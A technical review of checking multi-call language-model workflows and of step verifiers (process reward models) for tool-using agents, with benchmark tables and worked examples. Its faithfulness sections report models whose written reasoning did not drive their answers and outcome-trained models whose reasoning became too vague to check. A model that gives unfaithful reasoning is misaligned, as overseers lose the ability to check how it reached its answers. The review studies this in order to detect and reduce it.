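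Testing calls separately is most useful when it shows which kind of call is failing. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy separately for calls that divide a problem, calls that solve a part, and calls that merge the solutions. One task was to take a certain letter from each word in a list and join the letters. A program can work out every correct intermediate answer for this task, so the researchers could score each call by exact match. A developer whose calls summarise papers or list trial arms has to write the correct answers by hand or check only some properties of the outputs.

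### A checking budget for 100 calls

Program checks take almost no compute, so a developer can run them on every output. A check by a model takes about as much compute as the call it checks. Asking a model three narrow questions about each output adds 300 calls to a workflow of 100. It would add about 57,000 calls to the taxonomy workflow, which averaged about 18,900 per run.

Suppose a workflow of 100 calls uses 60 to ask about one paragraph each, 30 to compare pairs of paragraphs, and the last ten to list the arms, describe them and write the answer. Each call has an independent 2% chance of being wrong. A model check catches 80% of wrong outputs and wrongly flags 2% of correct ones, and the workflow repeats a flagged call until its output passes. About 0.4% of the outputs that pass are still wrong. The table shows the chance that all the calls that matter are correct, first if only the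 last ten matter and then if all 100 do.

| Calls checked by a model | Extra calls | If the last ten matter | If all 100 matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 82% | 13% |
| The last ten | 11 | 96% | 16% |
| All | 107 | 96% | 66% |

Checking all 100 calls is well worth doubling the compute if every call matters, but if the earlier calls are redundant, ten checks achieve as much. On the first pass, 100 checks produce about 3.6 flags, of which only 1.6 are real errors. The false alarms would be a serious problem if one flag rejected the whole run, but here each one usually leads to only one repeated call and another check.

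Which calls matter depends on how the workflow combines their outputs. In Ought's placebo workflow, a single paragraph that indicated there was no placebo outweighed any number that indicated there was one. Suppose each of 60 paragraph calls has an independent 1% chance of wrongly answering "no placebo". The paragraph route then has a 45% chance of misclassifying a paper on a placebo trial. Requiring two "no placebo" answers would reduce that chance to 12%, but it would miss a paper that says only once that its trial had no placebo. Since Ought's workflow classified 98% of its test trials correctly, false "no placebo" answers were probably rare in practice.

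Even when the earlier calls are redundant, a developer should check some of them to notice if they get worse. Checking ten of the other 90 calls at random in each run gives 300 checks after 30 runs. With the error rates above, those checks produce about 11 flags. If a new model gets 10% of the calls wrong, they produce about 29 flags. The random checks do little to protect any single run, but they can show the developer that a call needs a new test or prompt.

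The least realistic assumption is that repeated calls succeed or fail independently. A model that misreads a sentence once may well misread it again, and a check by the same model may accept the misreading. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite studies in which models tended to agree with their own earlier answers even when those answers were wrong. Changing the prompt or using a different model for the check may help.

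### When correct outputs do not add up

Even perfect checks of separate calls can miss errors in how the workflow combines their outputs. In an example from the paper by Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues, the question is whether Tyrnava and Tindaya are in the same country. One call answers that Tyrnava is in Finland, another that Tindaya is in Spain, and a merging call should answer "no". If it answers "yes", the final answer is wrong even though the first two outputs are correct.

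*Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, by Press and colleagues (2022), named this kind of failure the compositionality gap. The gap is the share of questions a model gets wrong among those for which it answers every subquestion correctly. If a model answers all the subquestions correctly for 500 questions but gets 200 of those questions wrong, its gap is 40%. Reppert and colleagues report that Press and colleagues found a gap of about that size. The gap narrowed when the model wrote a chain of thought, and narrowed further when it asked and answered its own follow-up questions.

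The figure is a poor estimate of how often a merging call fails today. The models date from 2022, and the definition doesn't require a model to have its sub-answers available when it answers the whole question, as a merging call does. A developer would get a better estimate by giving the workflow's own merging call correct sub-answers and counting its wrong answers, much as Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues measured merging separately.

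In their tests with Llama 3 70B, a mistake in one part often carried over into the merged answer, so they tell the merging call that it can fix any mistakes it finds. That can save a run, but it also lets the model replace a correct sub-answer with a wrong one. Splitting the problem also adds steps that can fail. When the prompt included examples of the letter task, splitting didn't help with lists of up to 20 words, but it beat the best alternative on lists of 50.

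Outputs can also contradict each other. In a workflow that extracts details of a trial, one call might report from the abstract that 200 people took part, while another reports from the results that the researchers analysed 184. Both outputs match their sources, but a draft that gives both as the number of participants is confusing or wrong. Comparing every pair of 100 outputs would take 4,950 comparisons. To reduce that number, each call can record what its figure describes, such as "participants assigned" or "participants analysed", and a program can compare only entries with the same label.

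A program can't easily do this for a story, so somebody has to read the finished text to find the faults that remain. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' workflow put each edit through several checks, yet one finished story used "she" confusingly for two characters. Another jumped in time and place because the workflow had never selected one of its scenes for editing. When 200 online workers compared the finished stories with ones written from a single prompt, 124 preferred the workflow's imagery, but only 93 preferred its plot.

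Omissions are the most common of these failures in Ought's case studies, and checking the answering call against its input usually can't reveal them. A developer can sometimes change the workflow so that omissions are easier to detect or can't happen. For example, Ought's placebo workflow asked about every paragraph, so it didn't have to choose the right one. A mistake in such a workflow is a wrong answer about a particular paragraph, which a verifier can check.

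Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues took the same approach to taxonomies by putting every item through the whole workflow. The workflow didn't lose or invent any items. When they asked the model for a whole taxonomy in one request, 84% of the results omitted at least one item, and the 129 taxonomies contained 51 invented items in total. A program can ensure that every item is included because the full list is known, but it can't do this for trial arms because finding out which arms exist is part of the task.

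### When a correct step did not produce the answer

A step can be correct and still have no effect on the answer. A model may decide on "no placebo" early and then write a sensible analysis that reaches that conclusion. Someone who checked that analysis would learn little about why the model gave the answer, or whether the same method would work on another paper. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer.

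*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of answering questions such as whether Scooby Doo would fit in a kangaroo's pouch.

- In ordinary chain of thought, the model reasons step by step in one response.
- In chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes subquestions and answers them, still in one response. It might ask what kind of animal Scooby Doo is, how big a Great Dane is, and how big the pouch is.
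- In factored decomposition, the model answers each subquestion in a separate call that doesn't include the original question. A final call receives the question and all the sub-answers.

The researchers used 1,200 multiple-choice questions and a model with the same base as Claude 1.3. To test whether the answer depended on the reasoning, they had the model add a mistake to one step and rewrite everything after it, then asked for the answer again. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start. The model's reasoning never mentioned the suggestion, so a drop in accuracy meant the reasoning had left out something that influenced the answer.

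| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one response | Subquestions in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after an added mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Radhakrishnan and colleagues conclude that answering subquestions separately makes reasoning more faithful but somewhat less accurate. The two tests suggest different explanations for the gain in faithfulness. Writing subquestions, even within one response, produced most of the increased sensitivity to mistakes, so separate calls contributed little to it. Separate calls made the clearest difference when the user suggested a wrong answer, because the calls that answered subquestions did not include the suggestion. In a third test, where the correct answer to every example in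 the prompt was "A", the three methods hardly differed.

Even with separate calls, about two-thirds of the answers stayed the same after an added mistake. Some of those mistakes may not have mattered. If a sub-answer gives the wrong weight for a Great Dane, for example, the dog still won't fit in the pouch. But the final call also received the original question and could have answered it from general knowledge, so the setup doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on the sub-answers.

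The separate calls introduced some problems. The model sometimes wrote a subquestion that nobody could answer without the original question, then asked it again instead of rewording it. Occasionally the sub-answers supported more than one choice, and the model picked one without explaining why. In either case, a verifier could approve each sub-answer without being able to determine how the model had reached its conclusion.

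In April 2026, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, asked what happens to written reasoning when training rewards only the final answer. They cut the reasoning off after each token and measured how likely the model was to give its final answer at that point. If pₖ is that probability after k tokens and p is the probability after all T tokens, their measure of causal importance is

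CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p), for k = 1 to T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two probabilities, which is zero when they are equal and grows as they move further apart. Suppose the probability is 0.9 after the full reasoning. If it was 0.9 throughout, CIR is zero. If it was 0.1 for the first half of the tokens and 0.9 for the second, CIR is about 0.27 with base-2 logarithms.

A second measure, sufficiency, tests whether the reasoning is clear enough to point to an answer. The researchers removed the stated answer and gave the remaining reasoning to GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if GPT-4o mini gives the same answer both times. The test is lenient because reasoning can pass with important steps missing.

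The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency fell on 17, and the final CIR was below 0.1 on 18. On one matrix puzzle, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan without the intermediate matrices, which would have left a step verifier almost nothing to check.

The model may not have needed written steps for those puzzles, so low causal importance doesn't mean that it was hiding its real reasoning. Yu and colleagues tested this by training models to answer directly. These models did about as well as the ones that reasoned where both measures had ended low, but were 18 points less accurate on average where at least one was high.

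Two remedies worked in these experiments. The first was to train the model on just 64 worked explanations from a stronger model before the reward training. On eight of the puzzles with the lowest scores, this raised causal importance from about 0.05 to 0.4 and sufficiency from below 0.1 to about 0.65. The second was to add either measure to the reward, which improved both measures without reducing accuracy. All the models had 7 billion parameters or fewer and wrote their reasoning in one response, so the exact rates probably don't carry over to large models or to workflows.

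The same question is easier to test in a workflow, because a developer can change the output of one call and rerun only the next call. In the drowning example, the third call should answer "yes" when its list includes the dog bite video and "no" when the list contains only the drowning video. If it answers "yes" both times, the answer is coming from something other than the list. For instance, the prompt might include the paper's title, or the model might have memorized the published paper during training.

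## Tests of step verifiers on tool-using agents

Developers can't predict every action an agent will take and write a check for each one, so they would rather have a single verifier that can judge any step. Many PRMs already exist for mathematics, and the simplest experiment is to try one on an agent's actions. Little work has done this. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* notes that PRM research has mostly dealt with tasks that don't involve interacting with an environment.

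### What a fair test needs

A fair test scores one verifier on both short chains and agents' runs, with the same weights, prompt, cut-off and measure. A lower score on the runs shows that the verifier carries over badly, but not why. Runs usually differ from mathematical chains in domain, length, tool use and how much the verifier can see. To separate the effects of these differences, researchers would have to change one at a time, for example by using five versions of a task.

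| Version | What changed from the previous version |
|---|---|
| The algebra problem, solved in one short response | |
| The drowning question with the paper in the prompt, answered in one short response | Domain |
| The same question, answered at length in one response | Length |
| The same reasoning as an agent's tool calls, logged in full | Tools |
| The same log without the inputs to each call | Visibility |

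The share of faulty steps should be the same in every test, because a verifier that approves nearly every step looks accurate when most steps are correct. The faults should also be equally hard to spot.

Tests need to account for length, because a longer run gives the verifier more chances to make a mistake even if no single step is harder to judge. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem for agents in *Benchmarking the Residual*. They propose predicting success on a long task from success on matched short stages, with the same agent configuration and with the stages fixed in advance. They call the logarithm of the ratio between predicted and actual success the horizon residual.

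The same calculation applies to verifiers. Suppose a verifier labels every step correctly in 90% of five-step chains. A 20-step run is as long as four such chains, so the verifier should label every step correctly in about 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of runs. If it does so in only 40%, the residual between expected and observed accuracy is ln(0.66/0.40), or about 0.5. Something about the longer runs then made their steps harder to judge, but the residual can't be used to determine the cause.

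None of the studies below meets all these conditions, but several meet some of them.

### Choosing between two tool calls

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of mathematical PRMs on tool use. Each test case contains the history of a run so far, descriptions of the available tools, and two possible next actions, only one of them correct. The verifier has to pick the correct action, so guessing scores 50%.

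The nearly 1,000 pairs come from four tool-use benchmarks, and the researchers made them in two ways. In offline sampling, a model receives the start of a known correct run and proposes the next action. For example, if the correct run on the drowning question searches for "control group" at step 2 and the model searches for "placebo" again, those two searches form a pair. In online sampling, a model completes a whole run on its own. If the run fails, another language model uses a reference solution to find the first wrong step and writes a corrected action. Online pairs therefore include histories that a real agent produced.

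A different action isn't always worse, so three language models voted on whether the "correct" action in each pair was strictly better. The researchers kept a pair if all three votes were yes, dropped it if all three were no, and had people check some of the rest. In a random sample of 100 results, people agreed with the models on 96.

In one pair, the user wants to copy some files into the folder backup_tests. The incorrect action gives the copy command full file paths. This would work on most computers, but the tool's description requires the source and destination to be in the current directory. The correct action changes directory first. A verifier can identify the correct action only by reading the tool's rules and keeping track of the agent's current directory.

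The table gives accuracy on the 445 test pairs for some of the 17 verifiers.

| Verifier | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 59.3% | 33.6% | 53.0% | 57.7% | 50.9% |
| Llemma-7B PRM | 41.5% | 64.1% | 45.0% | 60.8% | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.7% | 69.4% | 36.9% | 67.0% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 63.5% | 66.2% | 30.1% | 37.8% | 49.4% |
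| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 66.1% | 68.6% | 35.2% | 45.0% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 87.3% | 82.5% | 44.1% | 83.7% | 74.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 91.5% | 93.0% | 45.9% | 70.0% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised training on tool use | 38.1% | 65.1% | 47.7% | 77.7% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning on tool use | 84.7% | 73.3% | 86.4% | 70.0% | 78.6% |

The three mathematical verifiers average between 51% and 53%, and Li and colleagues conclude that PRMs trained on mathematics or web navigation don't transfer directly to tool use. The results support this, but they don't show that mathematical training did any harm. General models of similar size, such as Qwen3-8B, did about as badly, so the task may have been too hard for small models without special training. Math-Shepherd was a weak verifier even in mathematics. The paper lists one of its PRMs as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is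 the name of a problem-solving model, so it is unclear which verifier that score belongs to.

The Qwen verifier wasn't guessing, even though its average accuracy was near 50%. Random guesses would almost never score as low as its 29.7% on the 118 GTA pairs, and would rarely score as high as its 69.4% on the 86 ToolTalk pairs. Unless many answers were unreadable and counted as wrong, the verifier consistently favored some feature that is more common in incorrect actions in GTA and in correct actions in ToolTalk. Anyone who relies on it for a single application could therefore get worse results than from guessing. When the researchers used verifiers to choose among eight candidates, those with accuracy below 50% often made the agent worse.

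The BFCL results are odd because GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, two of the three models that voted on the pairs, later picked the "correct" action less than half the time. Perhaps many pairs had mixed votes, or the models agreed too readily when told which action was supposed to be better. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored 86.4% on BFCL, but its training data included BFCL pairs made in the same way, so it may have learned patterns specific to the labelling process. It leads the large general models overall only because of the BFCL results. On the other three sets it averages 76%, compared with about 84% to 85% for the large models.

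The tool-trained verifiers' training pairs all came from BFCL and ToolSandbox, so GTA and ToolTalk test how well these verifiers transfer. On those two sets, Qwen3-4B averaged 64.9% before training. Supervised training lowered this to 51.6%, or to 56.0% when the model also wrote out its reasoning, while reinforcement learning raised it to 79.0%. A verifier can therefore fail to carry over from one set of tools to another, and the training method can matter as much as the training data.

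### Judging from screenshots

*CUARewardBench* (2025), by a team at Tencent, tests verifiers on agents that operate a computer through its screen. It measures how accurately general models judge steps when much of the evidence is visual. It doesn't include any mathematical PRMs, so it can't show how well they transfer.

The benchmark has 272 runs by seven agents on tasks in ten categories of software, and each run has fewer than 25 steps. Human annotators marked whether each run succeeded and labelled 346 key steps that were either good but not obvious or bad but seemingly reasonable. These are harder to judge than ordinary clicks. Steps are labelled good or bad by whether they raise or lower the chance of success, much like the progress score in *AgentPRM*.

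The team reports precision, the share of "correct" verdicts that were right, and negative predictive value (NPV), the share of "incorrect" verdicts that were right.

| Verifier | Whole runs, precision | Whole runs, NPV | Key steps, precision | Key steps, NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 80.0% | 71.7% | 65.3% | 62.4% |
| GLM-4.5V | 82.9% | 77.6% | 69.5% | 64.2% |
| Ensemble that must agree | 89.8% | 93.3% | 81.7% | 85.1% |

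A verifier that approved every step would have a precision of 53%, so 69.5% is a modest improvement. The ensemble combines Qwen2.5-VL-32B with GLM-4.5V under two prompts, and gives a verdict only if all three agree. Its reported rates imply that it gave verdicts on only about 45% of the key steps and 65% of the runs. The team chose the combination on the benchmark itself, which probably inflates the result.

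To see what went wrong, the team sorted 53 of GLM-4.5V's mistakes about whole runs. They didn't do this for single steps.

- In 19 cases the model reasoned badly from correct observations. For one run, it noted that the agent had set the decimal separator to a comma as requested, then argued itself out of that conclusion.
- In 16 it misread a screenshot, for instance by missing that the last few characters of a line had no strike-through.
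- In nine it misunderstood the agent's action, such as a click on "OK".
- In eight it didn't know the software well enough.
- In one the evidence wasn't on the screen. The agent had compressed an image to under 600 KB, but no screenshot gave the file size.

Only the last of these is a visibility problem, which even a more skilled verifier could not have overcome. A larger share of the evidence would probably be hidden in runs that change files and databases.

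The benchmark also includes a verifier fine-tuned for computer use on 860 runs of 43 Chrome tasks. With the same prompt, its accuracy on key steps was 54.9%, compared with 55.8% for its base model. The team attributes this to the narrow training data. That may be right, but the verifier wasn't clearly better at judging steps in Chrome either, where its precision was slightly higher than the base model's and its NPV was lower.

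### Does training as an agent make a better judge?

Another way to get a verifier for runs is to start from a model that has learned to act. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) offers some evidence for this approach, although it tests the models on single-prompt reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, then used reinforcement learning to train five copies, each in one domain (mathematics, coding, science, instruction following or multi-turn tool use), and a sixth copy in all five.

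Each model then judged its own answers to mathematics, coding, science and instruction-following questions. In "outcome" judging, it received only the final answer. In "process" judging, it received the reasoning without the final answer and gave one verdict on whether that reasoning was sufficient, rather than a label for each step.

| Training | Outcome judging, average | Process judging, average | Outcome judging, IFEval | Process judging, IFEval | Its own IFEval answers that were correct |
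|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 71.8 | 83.3 | 81.6 | 72.3 | 79.5% |
| Mathematics | 76.8 | 77.0 | 77.8 | 64.2 | 80.6% |
| Coding | 73.9 | 77.5 | 81.0 | 65.5 | 78.7% |
| Science | 75.4 | 83.2 | 84.6 | 71.0 | 78.9% |
| Instruction following | 77.4 | 79.0 | 87.4 | 61.6 | 90.9% |
| Tool use | 77.1 | 91.1 | 85.1 | 88.5 | 81.3% |
| All five | 73.9 | 58.1 | 80.5 | 27.5 | 93.5% |

The model trained on tool use was the best process judge by a wide margin, and the only one whose average improved on the fine-tuned starting point. The researchers suggest that having to check tool results continually teaches an agent to monitor a sequence of steps.

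IFEval is a set of instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as "write exactly three bullet points". On IFEval, process judging did worse than outcome judging for every model except the one trained on tool use. According to the researchers, the judge approves the reasoning because it contains a good plan, and misses that the output breaks the rule.

If the scores are the share of correct verdicts, wrongly approving bad answers can't be the main reason for the loss. The model trained on instruction following got 90.9% of its IFEval answers right, so wrong approvals could account for at most 9.1 of the 38.4 points it lost. At least 29 points must come from rejecting good answers. For the model trained on all five domains, that figure is at least 66 points. The prompt told the judge to answer "insufficient" when it couldn't decide, and the researchers also counted unreadable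 verdicts as "insufficient". Reasoning alone often can't establish that an answer has three bullet points, so a cautious judge would reject it. In either case, the practical advice is to check format rules on the output.

The advantage of tool-use training needs similar caution, because each model judged its own answers rather than a shared set. On coding questions the tool-trained model scored 99.4, which is suspiciously high for predicting whether code works from the reasoning alone. Perhaps many failed attempts were easy to spot because their reasoning was obviously unfinished. A fairer comparison would have all the models judge the same answers, and would include some agents' runs.

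*CUARewardBench* makes a related comparison, on shared material, between Qwen2.5-VL and GUI-OWL, a pair of models made by training Qwen2.5-VL to operate computers. With one of the prompts, that training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at judging whole runs from 59.6% to 69.9%, but lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's from 75.4% to 73.2%. The team noticed that the larger model wrote much shorter reasoning after the training. Learning to operate computers may therefore help a weak judge, provided that it doesn't damage the model's reasoning.

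### Learning to judge steps from outcomes

Step labels for agents are expensive, so it would help if a verifier could learn to judge steps from outcomes alone. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method called TIPS, which they tested on both mathematics and agents. (Its first author also led the work on AgentProcessBench.)

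The model reads a problem and a solution, writes an analysis, labels every step, and then predicts whether the solution succeeded. It gets a reward of 1 if the prediction is right and 0 otherwise. For each solution, the system samples several responses and compares each reward with the group's average. If two of eight responses predict the outcome correctly, the average is 0.25, so those two get +0.75 and the other six get −0.25. Training then makes everything in the responses with above-average rewards more likely, including the step labels, which nobody checked.

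The idea is that a model which examines the steps properly will predict the outcome better. The researchers support it with an inequality. Let R be what the model has worked out about the outcome before writing anything, Z the analysis, Y the true step labels and D the true outcome. If the model predicts the outcome wrongly with probability P, then

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the amount of information the analysis carries about the step labels. On the right, H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the outcome before the analysis, H_b(P) is the entropy of the prediction error, and H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty that would remain even if all the step labels were known.

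Suppose two outcomes are equally likely before the analysis, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and the model is wrong 10% of the time, which subtracts 0.47 bits. In mathematics, the step labels nearly determine the outcome. If they leave a 2% chance of error, that subtracts another 0.14 bits, so the analysis must carry at least 0.39 bits about the steps. For an agent, the labels might leave a 20% chance of error, which subtracts 0.72 bits instead. The bound is then negative, so it doesn't guarantee that the analysis carries any information about the steps.

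Even the mathematical bound is weak, because it can never exceed 1 bit, whereas identifying the first error among ten steps, or reporting none, can take up to about 3.5 bits. An analysis could satisfy the bound by establishing only that there was an error somewhere. The researchers observed something like this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which kept getting better at predicting outcomes while its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. The support for TIPS therefore comes from its results rather than from the bound.

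| Base model | ProcessBench F1, before | ProcessBench F1, after | AgentProcessBench first-error accuracy, before | AgentProcessBench first-error accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 63.8 | 77.7 | 42.5% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 60.3 | 85.2 | 43.7% | 49.1% |

The result in mathematics is impressive for a small model trained on 3,200 solutions. The model beat GPT-5.4 (79.4) and Claude Opus 4.7 (79.3), but not o1-mini. Better problem-solving doesn't explain the gain, because training the same Instruct model to solve problems with reinforcement learning left its ProcessBench score slightly lower, at 62.8. The written analysis seems essential, since a version that output only labels gained 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 for the full version.

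The gains were much smaller on agents. A third model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 41.5% to 46.0% on average, rising 17.2 points on GAIA tasks and falling 3.2 on HotpotQA. The researchers trained the agent versions on 2,905 agent runs, so this didn't test whether a mathematical verifier works on agents. Those runs used tasks from the same four sources as the benchmark, and the overlap filter removed only tasks with nearly identical wording. Even with that advantage, all three models located the first error, or correctly reported none, in less than half of the runs.

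The researchers attribute the result to the looser connection between steps and outcomes. An agent can fail because it never took a necessary action, in which case no step it did take is clearly wrong. This is consistent with their explanation, but the two benchmarks also differ in their labels and scoring, which could contribute to the result.

The training method carries over in TIPS, and a similar result exists in the other direction, from agents to mathematics. Xi and colleagues retrained their agent verifier for grade-school mathematics and used it to guide a search through partial solutions. With Qwen2.5-3B and the largest search, it reached 73.4%, against 72.9% for an outcome reward model. A developer who reuses a method this way still has to collect new training data.

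### Domain, length, tools and visibility

Since no study varies all four factors separately, the best available evidence comes from comparisons that hold some of them roughly constant.

| Comparison | Domain | Length | Tools | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical PRMs on ProcessBench and on ToolPRMBench | Changes | Not matched | Change | Similar |
| Mathematical PRMs on planning problems | Changes | Not matched | None | Similar |
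| One PRM on easier and harder mathematics | Same | Not matched | None | Similar |
| Short and long runs in AgentProcessBench | Same | Changes | Same | Same |
| Full and reduced logs in TraceElephant | Same | Same | Same | Changes |

Verifiers can do worse in a new domain even when no tools are involved. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) tested PRMs on reasoning chains built from a formal language for planning problems. PRMs trained without planning data did substantially worse than those trained with it, and some approved most chains. Transfer was better in the other direction, since adding planning data to the training set also improved results in mathematics. Chi and Wang found that training on synthetic logic also helped in mathematics, but their verifier remained weak there. Lee and colleagues' tests in 14 subjects also suggest that a change of domain can hurt verifiers, although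 their labels changed along with the subjects.

A step verifier's score can drop sharply even within mathematics. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), a survey, collects published scores for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Its four F1 scores on ProcessBench average 73.5. On the error-locating task of Hard2Verify, a benchmark of harder mathematics, its F1 is 32.5. The two benchmarks calculate F1 somewhat differently, but that alone can't explain a gap of 41 points. A similarly low score on agents' runs would not be enough to show that tool use caused the drop, so any test on agents needs a comparison with chains whose errors are equally hard to find.

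The evidence on length comes from comparisons within one kind of task. Fan and colleagues found lower accuracy on the longest quarter of runs in AgentProcessBench, where tools were present throughout. *MemoryRewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models judge a language model's memory management, reports that accuracy always declined as trajectories grew longer. Both results suggest that length matters, but longer runs probably also come from harder tasks. Neither comparison includes a prediction from matched short pieces, so they can't separate the effect of more steps from the effect of harder steps.

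Researchers have isolated visibility better than any other factor. When Chen and colleagues removed only the inputs from TraceElephant's logs, GPT-4o became clearly worse at finding the failing step. That experiment used a prompted general model, so the size of the effect on a trained PRM is unknown. *CUARewardBench* compares a prompt that included only the run up to the step in question with one that included the whole run. Three models did better with the whole run and three did worse, but the prompts also asked different questions, so this comparison is rougher.

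No comparison here isolates the effect of tools. The closest is in the TIPS paper, which reports scores for the same untrained models on both solutions and agent runs. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 scored 63.8 on ProcessBench and 42.5 on AgentProcessBench, although solutions and runs have similar numbers of steps on average. But the first number is an F1 score and the second an accuracy, and the tasks have little in common, so the gap can't be attributed to tools. Measuring their effect would require writing the same reasoning twice, once as a single response with the tool results pasted into the prompt and once as an agent's run, and giving both to the same verifier.

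## Verifiers built for runs of many calls

Mathematical PRMs did little better than chance at choosing between tool calls, so four projects in 2026 designed verifiers for agents' runs from the start. One lets the verifier run code on the agent's files, one uses programs to check artefacts, one writes the agent's plan in a formal language, and one compares whole runs.

### A verifier that runs its own code

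An agent that analyses data writes code, runs it, reads the result and repeats. *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, from April 2026, found that existing PRMs missed such agents' silent errors, where the code runs without a warning but the result is wrong. In one run, an agent reported that it had drawn a pink zone around planned roads on a map of deforestation risk. The program saved the map without an error, but the zone wasn't on it, and the PRM marked the step correct. PRMs also scored exploratory steps too low, such as when an agent that hasn't seen a data file guesses the name of a column, gets an error, and then looks up the right name.

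The paper's own verifier, DataPRM, treats the agent's reasoning, its code and the result as one step. It receives the run so far, the new step, and its scores and explanations for earlier steps. Before scoring the new step, it can run code in the agent's environment and query other models about documents and images. It can therefore open the saved map and look for the pink zone, whereas a mathematical PRM has to judge a step from the text alone.

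A step gets 1 if it is correct and advances the solution, 0 if the agent can't recover from it, and 0.5 if it contains a mistake that the agent can correct from the feedback. Unlike the neutral label in AgentProcessBench, the middle score covers real mistakes, such as the wrong column name. The researchers justify the three values with a formula:

R = ½G + ½I

G is 1 if the step makes progress on the task, and I is 1 if its result provides new information about the environment. In the drowning run, a first search for "placebo" that finds nothing has G = 0 and I = 1, so it gets 0.5. Repeating the search gets 0. The formula would also give 0.5 to a step that makes progress without providing new information, but the scoring rules don't include that case.

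To build more than 7,000 training examples, the team had a large Qwen model attempt each task four times and kept the tasks on which its answers disagreed. DeepSeek-V3.2 then scored the steps, and its scores matched human judgement in 86 of 100 spot checks. The table shows accuracy on DABStep, a set of data-analysis tasks, when each verifier chose among 4, 8 or 16 runs.

| Verifier | 4 runs | 8 runs | 16 runs |
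|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 34.7% | 37.1% | 38.0% |
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 31.6% | 31.6% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | 29.6% | 26.9% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | 30.2% | 31.3% | 29.1% |
| GenPRM, 32B | 32.7% | 33.1% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, judging its own runs | 35.6% | 37.6% | 39.8% |
| DataPRM, 4B | 37.1% | 39.8% | 40.9% |

These percentages are out of 450 tasks. With 16 runs, DataPRM solved 184 of them, 13 more than a majority vote and five more than the 235-billion-parameter model. On 78 tasks from ScienceAgentBench, it solved 20, against 18 for the majority vote and 19 for the large model. These leads are small, and it is more impressive that a 4-billion-parameter verifier performed about as well as a model almost 60 times its size.

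The researchers call interaction with the environment critical. Letting the verifier run code over several turns raised the number of solved tasks from 152 to 165 with four runs to choose from, but only from 175 to 179 with 16. The middle score added two tasks with four runs and five with 16. DataPRM used about 21,500 tokens per sample, three times as many as GenPRM. It took 25 seconds, which the researchers cut to 3.3 by running checks in parallel on separate copies of the files.

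### Scoring artefacts against recorded evidence

The verifier that Xu and colleagues published in November 2026 gives each artefact, such as a quotation or an equation, a score

vⱼ = V(cⱼ; ξⱼ)

between 0 and 1. Here cⱼ is the artefact, and ξⱼ contains the task conditions and records needed to check it. V is a fixed program that might look for a quotation in a passage or rerun a recorded test. It uses neither the right answer nor a language model. Unlike a PRM for mathematics, it doesn't need everything that came before the step.

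The process reward for step t adds up the scores of the artefacts that the step produced:

pₜ = Σ ωⱼvⱼ

The weights ωⱼ are never negative and sum to at most 1 over the run. Steps with nothing to check don't count, but a check fails if the evidence it requires is missing. In training, each step's reward is

rₜ = (1 − w)pₜ, plus wE at the last step

where E is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. For the first 50 updates w is 1, so only the answer counts. After that, the system draws a random w between 0 and 1 for each group of four attempts at a question. If all four attempts have the same outcome, the outcome term cancels when the system compares them, and only the process rewards tell them apart.

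Suppose a developer applies this design to the drowning question. The agent searches the paper, lists the trial arms with a quoted sentence for each, and then answers with a supporting quotation. The verifier skips the first search, as Xu and colleagues' verifier does for HotpotQA questions, and then makes these checks.

- For the list, every quoted sentence must appear in the paper, and each must mention its arm.
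- For the answer, the quotation must appear in the paper, and any placebo that the answer names must be on the list.

The two steps each count for half, divided equally among the checks that apply, and w is 0.5.

| Run | Outcome | Process reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists both videos, answers "dog bite video" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives the same answer but invents the sentence about dog bites | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
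| Misses the dog bite paragraph, answers "no placebo" | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The same, with a rule that a trial needs at least two arms | 0 | 0.83 | 0.42 |

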